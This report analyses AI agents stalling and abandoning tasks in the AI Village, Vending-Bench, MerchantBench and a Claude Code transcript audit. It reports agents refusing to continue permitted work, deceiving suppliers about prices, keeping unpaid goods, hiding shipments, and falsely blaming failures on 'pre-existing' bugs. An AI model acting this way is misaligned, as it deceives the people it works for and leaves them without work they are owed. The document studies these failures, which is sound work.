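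Tekofsky's year-end review says that o3 and GPT-5 neglected their goals in favor of spreadsheets "for weeks on end". The episodes described in detail are shorter. o3 spent the games week this way, as well as some days just before it scrolling through a sheet's version history. In the first days of the merchandise contest, it gave the other agents largely invented technical support until the staff reminded it to open a store. o3's episodes could plausibly add up to weeks, but there is less detailed evidence for GPT-5 in 2025.

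### Why the easy action wins

According to Tekofsky's recap of the first month, the agents spent so much time on documents, progress trackers and reports that the staff urged them to do something else. Once they stopped the paperwork, they often did not know which actions would advance the goal. Kozobarich attributes this to the lack of a scoreboard for open-ended goals. An agent has to make up its own signs of progress, and more paperwork is an easy one to choose.

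The everyday tools make this worse because they always return something:

| Action | What comes back | How soon | What would finish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the inbox | A list of messages, new or old | At once | A reply that someone else must write |
| Search the Village's history | A written answer | At once | Nothing |
| Extend a spreadsheet | More filled cells | At once | Nothing |
| Ask strangers for donations | Often silence | Days, if ever | Reaching the target |

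Suppose an agent has just published an appeal for donations, and its goal doesn't specify a next step. Checking the inbox takes a couple of actions and gives a readable result, even if nobody has written. The model uses the record of past results to choose its next action, and an empty inbox suggests checking again later. When the agent saves its notes, it may write that it is awaiting replies, and the next session starts from there. Although each step is sensible by itself, none of them raises money.

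Kozobarich quotes one of the agents, Claude Opus 4.6, describing something similar: "the path of least resistance is to keep posting." A model has no special knowledge of its own workings, so the remark is more useful as a description than as evidence of a cause. Stronger support comes from an experiment outside the Village, also reported by Kozobarich, in which the political scientist Andy Hall had agents write a constitution to govern how they made policy recommendations. The constitution grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000, and the agents spent more time debating procedure than making policy, despite incentives to do the opposite.

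The games week doesn't fit this explanation well, at least for o3. The contest had a clear score, the number of games finished. Each move in 2048 takes one key press and changes the board immediately, so the game is as easy and responsive as any inbox. o3 left it after a single session, but Claude Opus 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet settled on it and played for most of the week. An easy action with a quick result can evidently keep an agent on its task as well as draw it away. o3's old to-do items explain its behavior better than the vagueness of the goal does.

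Other models had the same kind of goals and largely the same harness, and Tekofsky found the Claude models much better at staying on task. Open-ended goals are therefore at most part of the cause. The rest could come from training or from each agent's accumulated memory, and the Village data can't separate the two. A cleaner test would be to give fresh copies of one model the same fundraising goal, some with a list of concrete next steps and some without, and compare how often they turn to the inbox. If the lists made no difference, that would seriously weaken the case that open-ended goals are a cause.

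### Newer models

By the end of 2025 the staff saw a clear improvement. Tekofsky's review reports that GPT-5.2 had shown neither of o3's main failures, which were abandoning goals for spreadsheets and inventing resources such as a phone or a budget. Later agents also stayed on task longer than those from early 2025, which became distracted within minutes or hours.

That verdict came early in GPT-5.2's stay, which began after GPT-5.1 had itself only arrived in mid-November. GPT-5's record is a reason for caution. In September 2025, Tekofsky wrote that GPT-5 seemed free of its predecessors' problems so far, but that it was too soon to tell. By the year-end review, she was describing GPT-5 and o3 as notorious for neglecting their goals.

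Tekofsky also noted that effectiveness still often dropped once the agents had done the most obvious tasks. The easy-action explanation would predict this, because a capable agent finishes the obvious tasks faster but then still has to invent a next step.

In 2026, during the Village's second charity fundraiser, GPT-5.4 repeatedly searched the Village's history to monitor what was going on. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, describes this as a new kind of busywork in a model that no longer paused like GPT-4o or looped like GPT-4.1. The latest chat was already in GPT-5.4's prompt, so frequent searches of the recent past probably gave it little new information. The fundraiser brought in $510, about a quarter of the previous year's total, but Tekofsky attributes the drop mainly to a smaller human audience, so it should not count as a measure of stalling.

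Models from other companies have also idled. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, joined in the last days of the fundraiser, posted heavily on message boards for agents, and then waited. Tekofsky suggests it may have picked up the group's bad habits. The staff have also added an automatic message for agents that seem to be idling. AI Digest reports that the system sent this message six times in June 2026 to DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model.

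GPT-5 often monitored things instead of acting. In the summer of 2026 its assigned role was village prankster, and it planned surprises on web pages that stayed offline for weeks. According to the summary in AI Digest's *GPT-5*, it posted hundreds of status checks on those pages instead of surprises. When Binksmith nudged it, GPT-5 conceded that silent watching might not meet the goal. The hosting service was in fact returning an error page, but according to the same summary, GPT-5's best surprises were riddles and guessing games, which other agents played and which did not depend on the launch. On 20 November its last five sessions all had the same title, ending in "start polling", and began nine to eleven minutes apart.

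Automation can let an agent wait using far fewer actions. GPT-5.1 spent weeks on a batch of data that never arrived, according to AI Digest's *GPT-5.1*, and one of the things it set up was a script that looked for the data every 30 seconds. A script like that uses none of the agent's own actions while it runs, but it helps only if the agent works on something else in the meantime.

Some of the waiting in 2026 was probably correct. From July GPT-5.4's goal was to get its art onto people's walls, which required human replies, so monitoring its forms and email was part of the job. Three people or households eventually confirmed permanent placements. But AI Digest's *GPT-5.4* also describes dozens of tiny website updates a day and hundreds of nearly identical status reports. In November the staff put Claude Fable 5.2 in sole charge of a new project. GPT-5.4 then wrote in its notes that it should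 stand by silently unless that agent assigned it work, and it spent its last five sessions on standby. If Claude wanted this, GPT-5.4 was following instructions and any waste came from how the work was delegated, but if GPT-5.4 read too much into a request to stay out of the way, it was stalling. The notes alone can't show which happened, because GPT-5.4 wrote them.

The agents seem to have become somewhat less interested in their inboxes. Binksmith writes that the 2026 agents are usually absorbed in their work and often do not read or act on incoming email. When GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 kept checking something, it was usually an item their own notes listed as pending.

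### What a count would need

None of this yields a rate. Tekofsky's statistics post from September 2025 covers hours, words and sentiment for 12 agents, but not how many actions served the goal. The totals on AI Digest's profile pages are the closest public figures:

| Model | In the Village | Active hours | Computer actions per hour | Chat messages per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | April 2025 | 18 | 109 | 13 |
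| o1 | April 2025 | 30 | 75 | 12 |
| GPT-4.1 | April to May 2025 | 64 | 55 | 46 |
| o3 | April to November 2025 | 520 | 130 | 14 |
| GPT-5 | Since August 2025 | 1,841 | 98 | 4 |
| GPT-5.1 | Since November 2025 | 1,586 | 121 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Since March 2026 | 1,207 | 139 | 5 |

GPT-4.1 sent almost one chat message for every computer action because it was looping. The other stalls don't show up in activity counts. o3, the agent most prone to leaving its goals, was among the busiest because it spent a week scrolling through a browser history, which took many actions.

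The public dataset could support more precise measurements. It has about 233,000 timeline events, with separate types for waiting, pausing and searching the history, and about 37,000 computer sessions, each with the goal the agent wrote for it. A researcher could count each model's waits and history searches per active hour, and calculate the share of its sessions whose stated goal was to check email, poll or stand by. For o3's games week, comparing the session goals with the assigned goal would replace "nearly all week" with a percentage.

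Someone would still need to read a sample of the counted events, since the same event type covers GPT-4o's unexplained pauses and GPT-5.4's possibly ordered standby. Comparisons across years are also difficult because the staff have changed the prompts, tools and memory system. AI Digest publishes a dated log of these changes for this reason. One change was the automatic idling message, so a drop in waiting after its introduction might come from the message as easily as from a better model.

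## Vending-Bench: a simulated shop where agents wait and give up

Unlike the Village, a simulation lets researchers run the same model from scratch several times and measure how often it stalls. In February 2025, Andon Labs, a company that tests how well AI agents run small businesses, published *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a simulation in which an agent operates a vending machine. Each step is deliberately simple, so a failure would suggest trouble staying on the task rather than a lack of skill.

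### The set-up

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to keep the machine in its location. To earn money, it has to find wholesalers with a search engine, order by email, stock the machine when the goods arrive, set prices and collect the cash. OpenAI's GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies, using real information about each company. A formula calculates daily sales from the price, the weekday, the season, the weather and the range of products.

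The agent can read its email, storage and bank balance directly. For physical tasks, such as stocking the machine, it instructs a second agent that stands in for a human worker. Each tool call moves the simulated clock forward by five minutes to five hours. One tool skips to the next morning, when the agent gets a notice of sales and new email.

Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the fee ten days in a row. Most runs used about 25 million tokens and took five to ten hours. The agent sees only the latest 30,000 tokens of the record, but it can save information in a scratchpad and two databases. For comparison, one person with no knowledge of the task played for five hours through a chat interface with the same instructions and tools.

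When an agent in Vending-Bench replies without a tool call, the run doesn't end, and the harness prompts the agent to continue its mission by using its tools. Agents that give up therefore stay in the simulation, sometimes for more than a thousand messages.

### One misread delivery

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, had the best average score. Its shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days and went wrong as follows:

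1. The agent orders stock and receives a confirmation email with an expected delivery date.
2. On the morning of that date, it tells the second agent to fill the machine. Deliveries can come later in the day, so the goods are not in storage yet and the second agent reports an error.
3. The agent takes the error for a system failure. It also gets a rule wrong and believes that ten days without sales will end the business, when only ten days of unpaid fees would.
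4. At message 190 it searches for emergency contacts, and then it writes to an "executive team" that does not exist.
5. At message 245 it gives formal notice that the business is closing.
6. The daily fee continues. Because the agent believes it has closed the business, it reports the $2 charges to the FBI as cybercrime.
7. The harness tells it to continue, and it refuses on the grounds that "the business is dead". The run ends at message 1,076.

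More than three quarters of the messages came after the closing notice. In one of its last reports, the agent said it had lost $24 and had $476 left, the lowest final net worth among Sonnet's five runs. That was enough to pay the daily fee for another 238 days.

Backlund and Petersson note that a person could have recovered by waiting for the delivery email or checking the storage again later. The agent had tools for both. Its mistake resembles Gemini 2.5 Pro's with misclicks, because an empty storeroom is as consistent with a late delivery as with a broken system. But the Sonnet agent made it in a run of only about 18 days, without Gemini's long file of bug reports.

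This one misreading was the usual cause of breakdown in both strong and weak models. The shared cause makes the failures easy to compare, but it also means that a detail of the simulation, a date without an hour, set off many of them. Agents might break down less often in a business where nothing arrived later than they expected, but few real businesses are like that.

### Other ways of giving up

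In its worst run, OpenAI's o3-mini misread a delivery and went looking for someone who could resolve the problem. Later it stopped making proper tool calls. For about 1,300 messages, it wrote in ordinary text that it was advancing to the next day, so the day never advanced. The agent was trying to act but got the format wrong, so this failure is closer to a loss of ability than to the waiting it resembles.

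In its most profitable run, o3-mini spent long stretches only skipping from one morning to the next, without restocking or writing to suppliers. When Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee, GPT-4o mini's sales did not improve, and it seemed to get stuck skipping days too. Skipping a day is easy to repeat, like checking an inbox, because it always works and brings a new report each morning. Without a fee, it also costs nothing.

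Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, before its order arrived, and decided that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It wrote to the supplier every day, shortening its deadline for legal action from 30 days to one second and raising its demands to $30,926.50 over an order worth $272.50. The daily fee used up its money while the products sat in storage. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half of its starting balance. In Sonnet's second-shortest run, the agent did not understand how to stock the machine, blamed its poor sales on the location, and began researching permits for a new location.

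Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered after giving up. At message 245 it declared that the business had failed. At message 970 it wrote, "Please, give me something to do. Anything," and offered to search for cat videos or write a screenplay about a sentient vending machine. About 30 messages later it was writing about itself in the third person, as a character in a story who checks the inbox and notices that the delivery email was dated after the failed attempt to stock the machine. The agent tried to stock the machine again, found the goods were there, and made some sales.

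The delivery email had apparently been available for most of that time, and the agent had to compare two dates. It also needed a harness that kept the run going when it tried to quit. Under the common rule that a plain message ends the run, it would have stopped at message 245, before the agent recovered.

### The scores and their spread

Net worth includes cash, money still in the machine and unsold stock. The benchmark measures stalling by the number of days until the agent stops making sales.

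| 2025 results | Mean net worth | Lowest net worth | Days until sales stop | Share of run before that | Days until memory is full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 82% | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 80% | 52 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 67 | 100% | n/a |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 44% | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 71 | 73% | 57 |
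| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 15 | 42% | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 13% | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 50 | 56% | 47 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50% | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 25 | 16% | 111 |

On average, every model stopped selling before its run ended. The human kept selling until their run ended on day 67, well before Sonnet's sales usually stopped, so the human's 100% covers a shorter period. It also comes from a single run. The human thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however often they played, which is plausible but untested.

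The same model could behave very differently from run to run, which averages hide. Sonnet increased its net worth in three of its five runs and sold nothing in another. Gemini 1.5 Flash had one good run and four that failed within days. Some of this variation comes from the environment. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a later business simulation, notes that suppliers whose emails are written by a language model add randomness to every run, so two identical agents can get different offers. Five runs are enough to show that a model sometimes breaks down, but too few to estimate how often.

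The stalling measure also does not distinguish between causes, because sales stop both when an agent cannot place an order and when it declares that the business has failed.

### Is it the memory?

Backlund and Petersson concluded that growing input cannot fully explain why the agents' sales stopped. Language models often do worse as their input grows, and long runs produce a lot of input. But across the nine models, they found a correlation of only 0.167 between the day a model's 30,000-token memory filled up and the day its sales stopped.

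The correlation is weak evidence, though. It depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro, whose memory took 111 days to fill and whose sales stopped after 25 days. Without that model, the correlation across the other eight rows rises to about 0.81. But even a high correlation wouldn't show that full memories cause breakdowns. A model that uses fewer messages per day covers more days in its 2,000 messages, which tends to increase both the time until its memory fills and the time until its sales stop.

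Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory filled and its input stopped growing. Haiku's sales stopped 24 days before its memory filled. For three of the Gemini models, the two events came within a week of each other, so the timing alone doesn't show whether full memory caused sales to stop.

In a separate test, Backlund and Petersson ran GPT-4o mini with memory sizes of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens. The agents with more memory did worse, and even those with 10,000 tokens declined over time. Agents used note-taking tools about equally often at all three sizes. The test covered only one small model, with a handful of runs per setting, so it is better evidence that extra memory doesn't prevent the decline than that it does harm.

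These results show that running out of room in the model's context window does not explain the agents' breakdowns. The models could accept between 100,000 and 2 million tokens, and the harness gave them at most 30,000 in the main runs and 60,000 in the memory test. Losing information could still be a cause, because the harness drops the oldest text once the memory is full. An agent can then lose a supplier's address or the reason for a decision unless it saved them and looks them up. Sonnet wrote long daily summaries to its scratchpad and never read them back. No one tested whether agents quit because they expect to run out of context, as was later suspected of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

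### Vending-Bench 2

All these models are now old. Andon Labs has since built a successor that runs for a full simulated year instead of a fixed number of messages, which takes an agent 3,000 to 6,000 messages. *Vending-Bench 2* describes harsher conditions, in which suppliers may try to cheat, deliveries can run late, trusted suppliers can go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The agent's prompt states that its score is the bank balance at the end of the year.

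In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the models then listed with an average of $15,515 from the same $500 start, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), posted on 24 September, reported six-run averages of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* also lists the results, but it takes them from Andon Labs' leaderboard, so it is not an independent check.

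Andon Labs reports that the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year. The simulation now deliberately includes late deliveries, so agents probably meet the old trigger more often, and the leading ones evidently get past it. But Andon Labs also added better note-taking, a reminder system and a clearer goal, all of which might reduce stalling even without newer models. Rerunning Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the new version would help separate the effect of these changes from the effect of newer models.

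The failures that Andon Labs now describes are mostly misconduct by agents that are still working on the task. Opus 5.5 cut its real prices by about 21% and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower amounts. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes and refused most customer refunds. Andon Labs counts a false price as a lie only if the true price was in the agent's context or the agent's reasoning shows that it made the number up, because models often misremember prices.

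Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no deception of the kind seen in Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but Opus 4.8 also made less money.

Some models fail without lying or giving up. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports Andon Labs' finding that GPT-5.1 trusted its suppliers too much and paid one that had already gone out of business. In the same article, Henry Shevlin, an AI ethicist at Cambridge, contrasts the "slightly dreamy, confused state" of earlier models with current models' good grasp of their situation. His comparison fits the transcripts, but the leaderboard covers more than 60 models and Andon Labs describes steady activity only for those at the top. Grok 4.3 averaged $35, and the published scores don't show whether it stalled or traded badly. The number of days until sales stop would show this, but Andon Labs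 no longer publishes it.

### MerchantBench: fading instead of melting down

A second simulation does measure activity, and its results are less encouraging. In *MerchantBench*, Shi, Tao and colleagues (2026) had agents run an online store for 365 simulated days, using records of 98,843 real products from a Chinese wholesale marketplace. The store lists up to 50 products but holds no stock, and the simulation buys each item from a supplier when a customer orders it. The agent starts with 2,000 yuan in cash and a 1,000-yuan deposit. The harness wakes it every 12 simulated hours, 730 times in all, and each time it can do as much or as little as it chooses before ending its turn.

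Shi and colleagues tested eight models in two harnesses, three times each. The ReAct harness is a bare loop with the store's tools, and the Hermes harness adds long-term memory, code execution and reusable written procedures. Three people with no e-commerce experience also ran the store for the full simulated year, as did a simple rule-based program that checked the listings daily and replaced bad ones.

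Vending-Bench measures activity as the share of wake-ups in which the agent made at least one call to the store's tools. It calculates this share for every 30-day period and reports the lowest. A figure of 20% means that in its least active 30 days, the agent called none of the store's tools at four out of five wake-ups.

| Operator | Final net assets (thousand yuan) | Activity in worst 30 days | Tool calls |
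|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 217.6 | 100% | 8,311 |
| Rule-based program | 24.5 | 100% | 3,236 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ReAct | 40.9 | 99% | 7,257 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Hermes | 52.9 | 66% | 4,831 |
| GLM-5.2, Hermes | 42.3 | 63% | 1,792 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Hermes | 35.6 | 32% | 1,138 |
| Qwen3.7-Max, Hermes | 59.5 | 22% | 1,366 |
| Qwen3.7-Max, ReAct | 20.7 | 11% | 815 |
| Kimi K2.6, Hermes | 24.0 | 18% | 969 |

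In MerchantBench, the best configuration earned about 27% as much as the humans, and six of the 16 finished below the rule-based program. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.2 were both in the top ten of Vending-Bench 2, so a good score there does not guarantee steady work in another simulation. MerchantBench predates GPT-6 Astra and the other September models, which might do better.

These agents mostly became less active over time instead of melting down. Qwen3.7-Max in ReAct was active at 68% of its wake-ups in one quarter, but that share later fell to 23%. As it did less, checks for supplier problems grew from 14% to 34% of its calls. It had stopped looking for new products and was mainly reacting to events, which resembles o3 going back to its inbox in the Village.

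One run resembled the abandonments of 2025. On day 104, Kimi K2.6 in Hermes concluded that its store could not recover, although it still had useful actions available. It then did nothing in the store at 355 of the remaining 523 wake-ups (about two thirds), even though the Hermes prompt tells agents to keep working until the task is complete. Shi and colleagues don't report in how many of the 48 runs an agent reached a similar conclusion.

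Wrong beliefs in memory did damage here too. In one run, Qwen3.7-Max recorded the wrong end date. On day 282, it believed that day 285 was the last day and stopped filling empty places in its store, though 83 days remained. It corrected itself only after day 285 had passed. In another run, Claude Opus 4.8 cut its store from 47 products to three because it believed that removing weak products would send more customers to the rest, but each listing in the simulation draws its own demand. An agent gets little feedback about such mistakes because missed sales do not appear in any report.

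Better memory tools helped agents' earnings more than their persistence. Agents in Hermes, which has those tools, finished with 53% more money on average than agents in ReAct, but the activity figures for the eight models average 39% in Hermes and 43% in ReAct. GPT-5.6 Sol earned more in Hermes but worked less steadily there.

An idle wake-up is sometimes reasonable. Qwen3.7-Max in Hermes had the highest average profit of any agent despite its low activity, so a store with well-chosen products can run for a while unattended. But its results varied widely between runs, and its strong winter profits faded in spring. Across the 16 configurations, agents that made more tool calls tended to earn more, with many exceptions. Shi and colleagues did not force idle agents to act, so their data can't show how much of the gap to the humans came from inactivity and how much from poor product choices.

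## Claude Code in spring 2026: dodged bugs and early stops

People who use agents at work rarely have the full record of the agent's actions that made it possible to measure stalling in the simulated shops. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is an exception because it saves a transcript of each session on the user's computer. On 2 April 2026 Stella Laurenzo, senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD, used such transcripts to support a complaint on the code-hosting site GitHub. In the title she called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates", and the complaint drew more than 2,200 reactions within days, according to vibecodehq's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. Her evidence covered 6,852 sessions, 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of the model's reasoning, and she included a count of how often the agent had tried to quit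 without good reason.

On 23 April Anthropic confirmed three faults in Claude Code. Two of them began after the rise in quitting that the audit describes, which limits how much of the audit's findings the three faults can explain.

### What the logs contain

The GitHub user benvanik posted the same totals in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), along with the underlying tables and a script. According to the opening lines, Claude produced the analysis from the poster's own data, and a closing note credits an engineer named Ben with the tools. The logs therefore seem to come from one engineer. TechRadar quotes Laurenzo as writing that every senior engineer on her team had similar experiences, but the audit has no figures for them.

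The logs run from 30 January to 1 April and cover four systems-programming projects. The audit's main measure is how many files the agent read for each edit it made:

| Period | Files read per edit | Edits to files the agent had not recently read | User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January to 12 February | 6.6 | 6.2% | 0.9 |
| 13 February to 7 March | 2.8 | 24.2% | 1.9 |
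| 8 to 23 March | 2.0 | 33.7% | 5.9 |

An agent that edits code it has not read is more likely to break something, and by the end the engineer was stopping the agent by hand about six times as often. But the baseline is small, since the percentages imply roughly 1,200 edits in the first period and more than 14,000 in each of the others. The work also changed, from one to three sessions at a time on two parts of one project in February to between five and more than ten sessions across ten projects in early March.

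These figures describe careless work rather than stalling, since an agent can edit badly without stopping. The evidence on stopping comes from a stop hook, a script that runs when the agent tries to end its turn and can send it back to work. This hook searched the agent's last message for phrases such as "should I continue". If it found a match, it blocked the stop and sent the agent a correction such as "Do not ask. Keep going." According to the audit, the hook made 173 catches in the 17 days after 8 March and none before.

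| Category | Catches | Example phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Dodging ownership of a failure | 73 | "not caused by my changes", "existing issue" |
| Asking permission | 40 | "should I continue?", "want me to keep going?" |
| Stopping early | 18 | "good stopping point", "natural checkpoint" |
| Labeling a known limitation | 14 | "known limitation", "future work" |
| Citing the length of the session | 4 | "continue in a new session", "getting long" |

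The engineer sent 3,975 prompts between 8 March and 1 April. If he spread them evenly, about 2,860 fell within the period the hook's log covers, so the hook fired on roughly 6% of turns.

### Calling a bug "pre-existing"

In the largest category, the agent blames the environment for a failed test. The test fails after the agent has edited the code, and the agent writes that the failure is "pre-existing" and ends its turn. "Pre-existing" is the first phrase on the script's list.

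An agent can check this claim much more easily than Gemini 2.5 Pro could check whether a button was broken. The earlier version of the code is normally still available, so the agent can run the same test on it. If the test fails there too, the agent was right, and if it passes, the new edits broke it.

The audit does not report how often the agent ran this check or how many of the 73 claims were false. The hook did not test the claims. It sent the agent a correction stating that all tests passed in the shared version of the code, so the agent's own work must have caused any failure. That is a reasonable assumption in a well-maintained project, but agents working side by side can break each other's builds, and some old bugs go unnoticed.

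The engineer's standing instructions told the agent to fix whatever it found broken, whoever broke it, so an agent that correctly identified an old bug and left it alone was still disobeying them. The 73 catches therefore mix false diagnoses with true ones that the agent should have acted on. In a project without such a rule, the user might want the agent to report an old bug and leave it alone, because fixing it would add unrequested changes.

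### Problems with counting phrases

The audit treats the absence of catches before 8 March as proof that the agent never behaved this way earlier. But it doesn't say when the engineer installed the hook, so there may have been no catches only because the hook was not yet running. The audit also states that he added each phrase after the agent had used it in an incident, so the hook must have missed the first use of every phrase.

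Two other figures in the audit support this interpretation. The engineer's own prompts contain six corrections for dodging ownership before 8 March and 13 after, so the behavior was not new. The increase may be larger than these counts suggest, since the later period was shorter and the hook was by then issuing many corrections itself, but 19 cases are few. The engineer also sent about 1,740 prompts in the first week of March. At the later rate of 6%, a working hook would have caught about a hundred stops that week. Most of the decline in how much the agent read had already happened by then, so a sudden jump in stops from zero on 8 March is hard to believe.

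Anyone with the transcripts could check whether the rise is real by running the published script over the last message of every turn since 30 January. If the phrases were rare in early February and common in March, the rise would be real regardless of when the engineer installed the hook. The audit does not include this recount.

Phrase-matching also catches harmless messages, because the script looks for its phrases anywhere in the last message and doesn't check whether the task is finished. "I fixed an existing bug" would trigger it, and so would "I ran the tests before my changes to get a baseline", which describes good practice. The script would also flag a note that a function is "getting long" as an excuse about session length.

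The script misses other stops entirely. It matches only listed phrases, so it doesn't catch an agent that falsely reports success or one that hands back a decision in other words, such as "Your call?" or "Execute or defer?" *Prompt discipline is engineering infrastructure* (2026), a practitioner's essay, gives both questions as examples and describes them as shortcuts disguised as deference. The script also counts only the first match in a message, so a message that calls a bug pre-existing and then asks permission to continue counts only as dodging ownership. After catching an agent once, the script lets it stop on its next try in the same turn. Both rules lower the count, and the first probably shifts some of it from permission-seeking to ownership-dodging.

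The counts are also inconsistent. The five categories sum to 149, not 173, and the log of catches by day sums to 176, although it covers only some of the projects. "Natural checkpoint", one of the example phrases, isn't in the published script, so the engineer may have used a different version for the count. These errors don't change the overall picture, but they show that nobody reconciled the tables before publication.

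Claude wrote the analysis. The engineer supplied the logs and built the tools, but the audit does not show how much of the result he checked. A language model can count tool calls reliably if it writes a correct script, and other people with the logs could repeat the counts. Its interpretations are less reliable. In the closing note, Claude writes that it cannot tell from the inside whether it is thinking deeply, then asks Anthropic to give back its ability to think. That limitation is a good reason not to treat the request as evidence that its thinking was reduced. Claude also assumes throughout that reduced thinking caused every change it lists, which the logs alone can't establish.

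### Cherny's reply

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, answered Laurenzo on GitHub. *The Claude Code Nerf*, a blog post of 7 April 2026, reports that he pointed to the default reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers or acts, and suggested that she raise it to high. Laurenzo replied that her team had been using the maximum setting for some time and that it had not helped.

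A lower default could not have affected the team if it used maximum effort in every session. But according to the same post, users had to set the maximum again in each new session, so someone starting many sessions a day could easily have left some at the default.

Cherny then offered another explanation on the discussion site Hacker News. On 9 February Anthropic had introduced adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how much to think on each turn. He acknowledged that the feature sometimes assigned no thinking and suggested switching it off. Anthropic closed the complaint as completed.

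Estimates of the length of the agent's reasoning fit this second explanation better. From early March, Claude Code no longer saved the text of the model's reasoning in the transcripts, so the audit estimated its length from the length of a coded signature attached to each block of reasoning. The two lengths had been closely correlated (0.971 over 7,146 blocks). The typical block fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February. It was about 560 in the first days of March and 600 after 12 March.

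The large drop therefore came before Anthropic lowered the default, and the typical block length hardly changed afterwards. The estimate could miss some of the effect, because a turn with no thinking probably leaves no block to measure. Still, these figures show no sign that the agent began thinking much less around 8 March, when the hook began catching it.

Anthropic also released a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, in February, and the audit does not separate its figures by model. Some of the early decline could therefore come from the new model or from how it handles the project's older instructions.

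### The three faults

Anthropic's postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traces users' complaints to three changes in the software around the model rather than in the model. It doesn't analyze early stopping, so the links to stopping below are possible mechanisms, and neither document reports a direct test of them.

The earliest change came on 4 March, when Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort was slightly less capable and much faster. Most users kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see, and the company restored high effort on 7 April. Some users suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power, but Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports that the company denied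 this.

Less thinking could lead to earlier stops. To know whether to hand back control, the agent has to compare its work with the user's request, and it would do that in its reasoning. If it skips the comparison, it can easily end its turn with a short summary or a question to the user. Less thinking could also lead it to call a test failure pre-existing, which takes one sentence, instead of finding the cause, which may take many steps.

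The second fault deleted the agent's earlier reasoning. Claude Code normally keeps this reasoning in the record, so that the reasons for previous edits are available to the model at each step. On 26 March Anthropic shipped a change that was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. By then the stored copy of the conversation would have expired, and a shorter record would take less processing. A bug made the software keep clearing the reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, leaving only the latest block. If the user sent a message during a tool call, the agent also lost its reasoning from the current turn. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

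An invented example shows how this could end a task early:

1. A user asks an agent to rename a function everywhere in a project.
2. The agent works out in its reasoning that this affects twelve files, and that one test will fail until it has changed the last of them.
3. It edits four files. The user goes to lunch and comes back 90 minutes later with a small question.
4. The software deletes the old reasoning. The record still shows four edits and a failing test, but the list of twelve files and the explanation for the failure are gone.
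5. The agent sees four finished edits and reports that the renaming is done, adding that the failing test looks pre-existing.

Gemini's memory file in the Village had the opposite gap, keeping conclusions without the screenshots behind them. In the postmortem, Anthropic links the bug to forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. The company also believes the bug used up some customers' allowances faster, because the software had to process more of each conversation from scratch.

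The third fault was a length limit that Anthropic added to the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of every session, on 16 April with the release of Opus 4.7. It held the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in its final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic wanted the new model to be less wordy. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but broader tests later found a 3% drop on one evaluation for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limit on 20 April.

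The notes an agent writes between tool calls stay in the record, so a 25-word limit on them could make the agent leave out parts of its plan. A limit on the final reply leaves little room to list the remaining work, so the user might think an unfinished job is done. Both effects would probably be small, because tasks that need more detail are exempt.

### The two timelines

| Date in 2026 | Changes to Claude Code | The engineer's logs |
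|---|---|---|
| 9 February | Adaptive thinking begins | 5.2 files read per edit that week |
| 16 February | | Down to 2.8 that week |
| 4 March | Default effort falls from high to medium | 2.5 that week |
| 5 to 12 March | Transcripts gradually stop showing reasoning | |
| 8 March | | First hook catches |
| 18 March | | Most catches in a day, 43 |
| 25 March | | Last day in the hook's log |
| 26 March | Bug begins deleting earlier reasoning | |
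| 1 and 2 April | | Logs end; Laurenzo files her complaint |
| 7 April | Default effort returns to high | |
| 10 April | Anthropic fixes the reasoning bug | |
| 16 to 20 April | Length limit in force | |

Only the lower effort setting came before the hook's first catches. The reasoning bug began the day after the last entry in the hook's log, and the length limit came two weeks after Laurenzo filed her complaint, so neither can have caused any of the 173 catches.

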